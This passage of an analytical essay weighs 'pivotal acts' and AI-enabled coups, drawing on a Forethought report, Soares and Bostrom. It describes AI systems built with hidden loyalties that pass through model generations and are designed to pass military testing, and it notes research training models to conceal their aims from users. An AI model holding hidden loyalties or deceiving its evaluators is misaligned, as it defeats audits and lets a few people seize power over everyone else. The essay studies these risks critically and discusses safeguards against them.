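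AI systems might also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI project could tell its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after that. Armies would test such systems before buying them, but a system designed to hide its loyalty would try to pass the tests. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims from users, though Forethought says this deception is still basic and easy to detect.

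Even if no army used AI systems, a few people might gain sole access to the most capable ones. Developers might restrict access because systems that can design weapons or break into computers are dangerous, but the restrictions might not apply to senior executives and officials. Those people could use the systems to manufacture drones secretly, or to plan a conventional seizure of power in far more detail than any human staff could. They could also hack any robots an army relied on.

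In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict, the project head surrounds the White House with robots and promises "a more rational governance structure". His original aim is to keep a dangerous technology away from people he considers irresponsible, and defenders of a pivotal act would describe their own motives the same way.

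Nearly all of this is speculation about systems that did not exist when Forethought wrote the report. The dangers also don't depend on AI being misaligned. Solving alignment could make a coup easier, because somebody planning one would need a system that reliably does what its owner wants.

Forethought proposes rules for AI systems, technical ways to enforce those rules, and ways to spread knowledge and access among more people. Several of these safeguards would also hinder a pivotal act.

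| Forethought's safeguard | What a group planning a pivotal act would need |
|---|---|
| Developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse illegal cyberattacks | A system that disables other people's computers on command |
| Companies tell outsiders what their best internal models can do | Rivals and governments that find out too late |
| Several independent bodies share access to the most powerful capabilities | A lead that nobody else can match |
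| Governments oversee any powerful AI research on weapons | Private development of the means to overcome armies |
| Auditors check models for hidden loyalties | Auditors who don't discover or report what the system is for |

A company can't easily adopt these safeguards and keep a pivotal act as a backup. Scott Alexander's compromise, that good people shouldn't plan such an act but might take the opportunity if it arose, has the same problem. Forethought hopes safeguards will prevent many coups by people who would seize power only if they happened to get the chance. But safeguards can't depend on anyone's opinion of a person's character, so a safeguard that stops bad people from getting that chance also stops good people.

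Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that some, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government, would be hard for one side to remove alone, and that removing others would harm powerful people who could resist. It also argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support the safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This last argument is least persuasive to a company that expects to reach AGI first and trusts itself to use it well.

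### Soares on leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares expects that some small group will have to perform a pivotal act. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't think one is attainable, though more modest coordination might succeed. He concludes that the job falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it, but he considers it morally imperative that these people not decide how the future goes. He thinks locking in today's morals forever would be as tragic as if the ancient Romans had locked in theirs.

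Soares wants the group to end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that lets people's values keep developing. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and takes its time deciding what to do next, though Soares would prefer a short one if that were enough. He thinks a group can solve much of the problem just by making no lasting decisions while under pressure.

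Soares is optimistic that a group that aligned AGI would manage this too. Without a deadline, people could study their options carefully. He says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values, and that they generally take equality and concern for people of every nation for granted. He also expects that anyone able to save the world would tend to be wise enough to give up the power.

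That last expectation is hard to accept. Skill at aligning AI doesn't make someone willing to give up control of it. The researchers may not get to decide, either. The scientists at Los Alamos didn't decide how to use the bomb, and a company's executives and government might have different plans from its researchers. Soares may be describing his colleagues accurately, but outsiders can't check this.

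One commenter objected that no process is neutral, because somebody has to decide whose values count, how to combine them, and which changes are improvements, and those choices will reflect the values of whoever makes them. The commenter didn't consider this a disaster but thought Soares should admit it. A defender of the post replied that people who thought carefully would agree on the most important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. They could bargain over other questions, and in a universe with abundant resources they could live differently where they disagreed. This may settle many disagreements, but it wouldn't settle who counts as a person, because anyone the process left out couldn't bargain.

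While enforcing the ban, the group would also have to decide which computers were too powerful, which hospitals and armies deserved exemptions, and how to treat people who resisted. If the ban lasted for decades, those choices would shape the society that was supposed to do the reflecting, even before the group handed over power.

### When central control might be worth its dangers

Nick Bostrom makes a more general case for strong central control in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would by default destroy any civilization that drew it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. They would have been a black ball if people could have made them at home from common materials, because a few murderous individuals could then have destroyed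 many cities.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless people change how they govern the world. Governments can't now reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and no one can reliably stop governments from harming the world. Among so many people and states, some will have destructive motives. Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that lets officials watch for dangerous activity. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he recognizes that a despot could abuse such a system. He argues that preventing devastation is a reason to create these powers, and that people must weigh it against the dangers.

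Someone who considers AGI a black ball can use this argument to show that central control might be worth major sacrifices. But Bostrom is asking what powers the world might need, and even if it needs them, they need not come from a private group. AI also differs from a bomb anyone could build in a kitchen, because inspectors can watch data centers instead of people, at least while the most dangerous systems need thousands of specialized chips.

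A calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk of tyranny might affect the case for a pivotal act. In the earlier pessimistic case without damage to institutions, an attempt with a 5 percent chance of success raised the chance of survival from 28 percent to about 31. Suppose survival with self-government is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and only a successful attempt could lead to permanent tyranny. If life under tyranny were worth half as much as life with self-government, the attempt would be worthwhile even if tyranny were certain to follow success. If life under tyranny were worth 0, the chance of tyranny after success would have to be below about 61 percent. If it were worth -1, the limit would be about 30 percent. People who disagree about pivotal acts may therefore agree about the odds and differ only over how bad permanent tyranny would be. The group has no special expertise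 on that question, and everyone else would have to live with its answer.

### Limits, duration and accountability

To answer these objections, a defender of unilateral action has to say what the group could do with its power, how long it would keep that power, and who could stop the group from abusing it.

Limits have to be built into the system or the organization, and outsiders have to be able to check them before the act. A promise to destroy only dangerous chips is a weak limit if the same machines could destroy anything else. It would be better if the system were physically unable to do other things, or if several independent bodies each had to approve its use. A blockade is already physically limited, because people chained to a door can do little besides block it.

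The longer a group that acted unilaterally holds power, the greater the risk of abuse. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone inside the group turns its power to their own ends, the chance that this happens at least once is about 9 percent over three years and about 46 percent over twenty. Anyone defending unilateral action therefore needs to specify an end date, or an event that ends the group's power whether or not the group agrees that it has occurred. A condition such as "when AI is safe" does not meet this requirement if the group decides what counts as safe.

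In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator to deal with a specific crisis, usually at the Senate's request, and the dictator had to step down within six months. This worked reasonably well for about three centuries. In 82 BC, Sulla captured Rome with his army and became dictator with no time limit, though he later resigned. In 44 BC, Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both men commanded soldiers who were loyal to them personally, so nobody could enforce the old limits. An AI workforce loyal to one person would have the same effect, without the risk that soldiers might get tired, desert or change their minds.

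The group would be accountable only if others could see what it was doing, have their objections heard, and remove it if it broke its rules. Protesters who block a road already answer to a court. A company that consulted several governments beforehand and gave them the means to shut its system down could be accountable too, though its act would be much less unilateral. A defender of unilateral action may object that those governments would veto the act or seize the system. If so, the group could act only by avoiding everyone who could hold it to its promises, and it would be asking billions of people to trust it permanently because it was right about AI.
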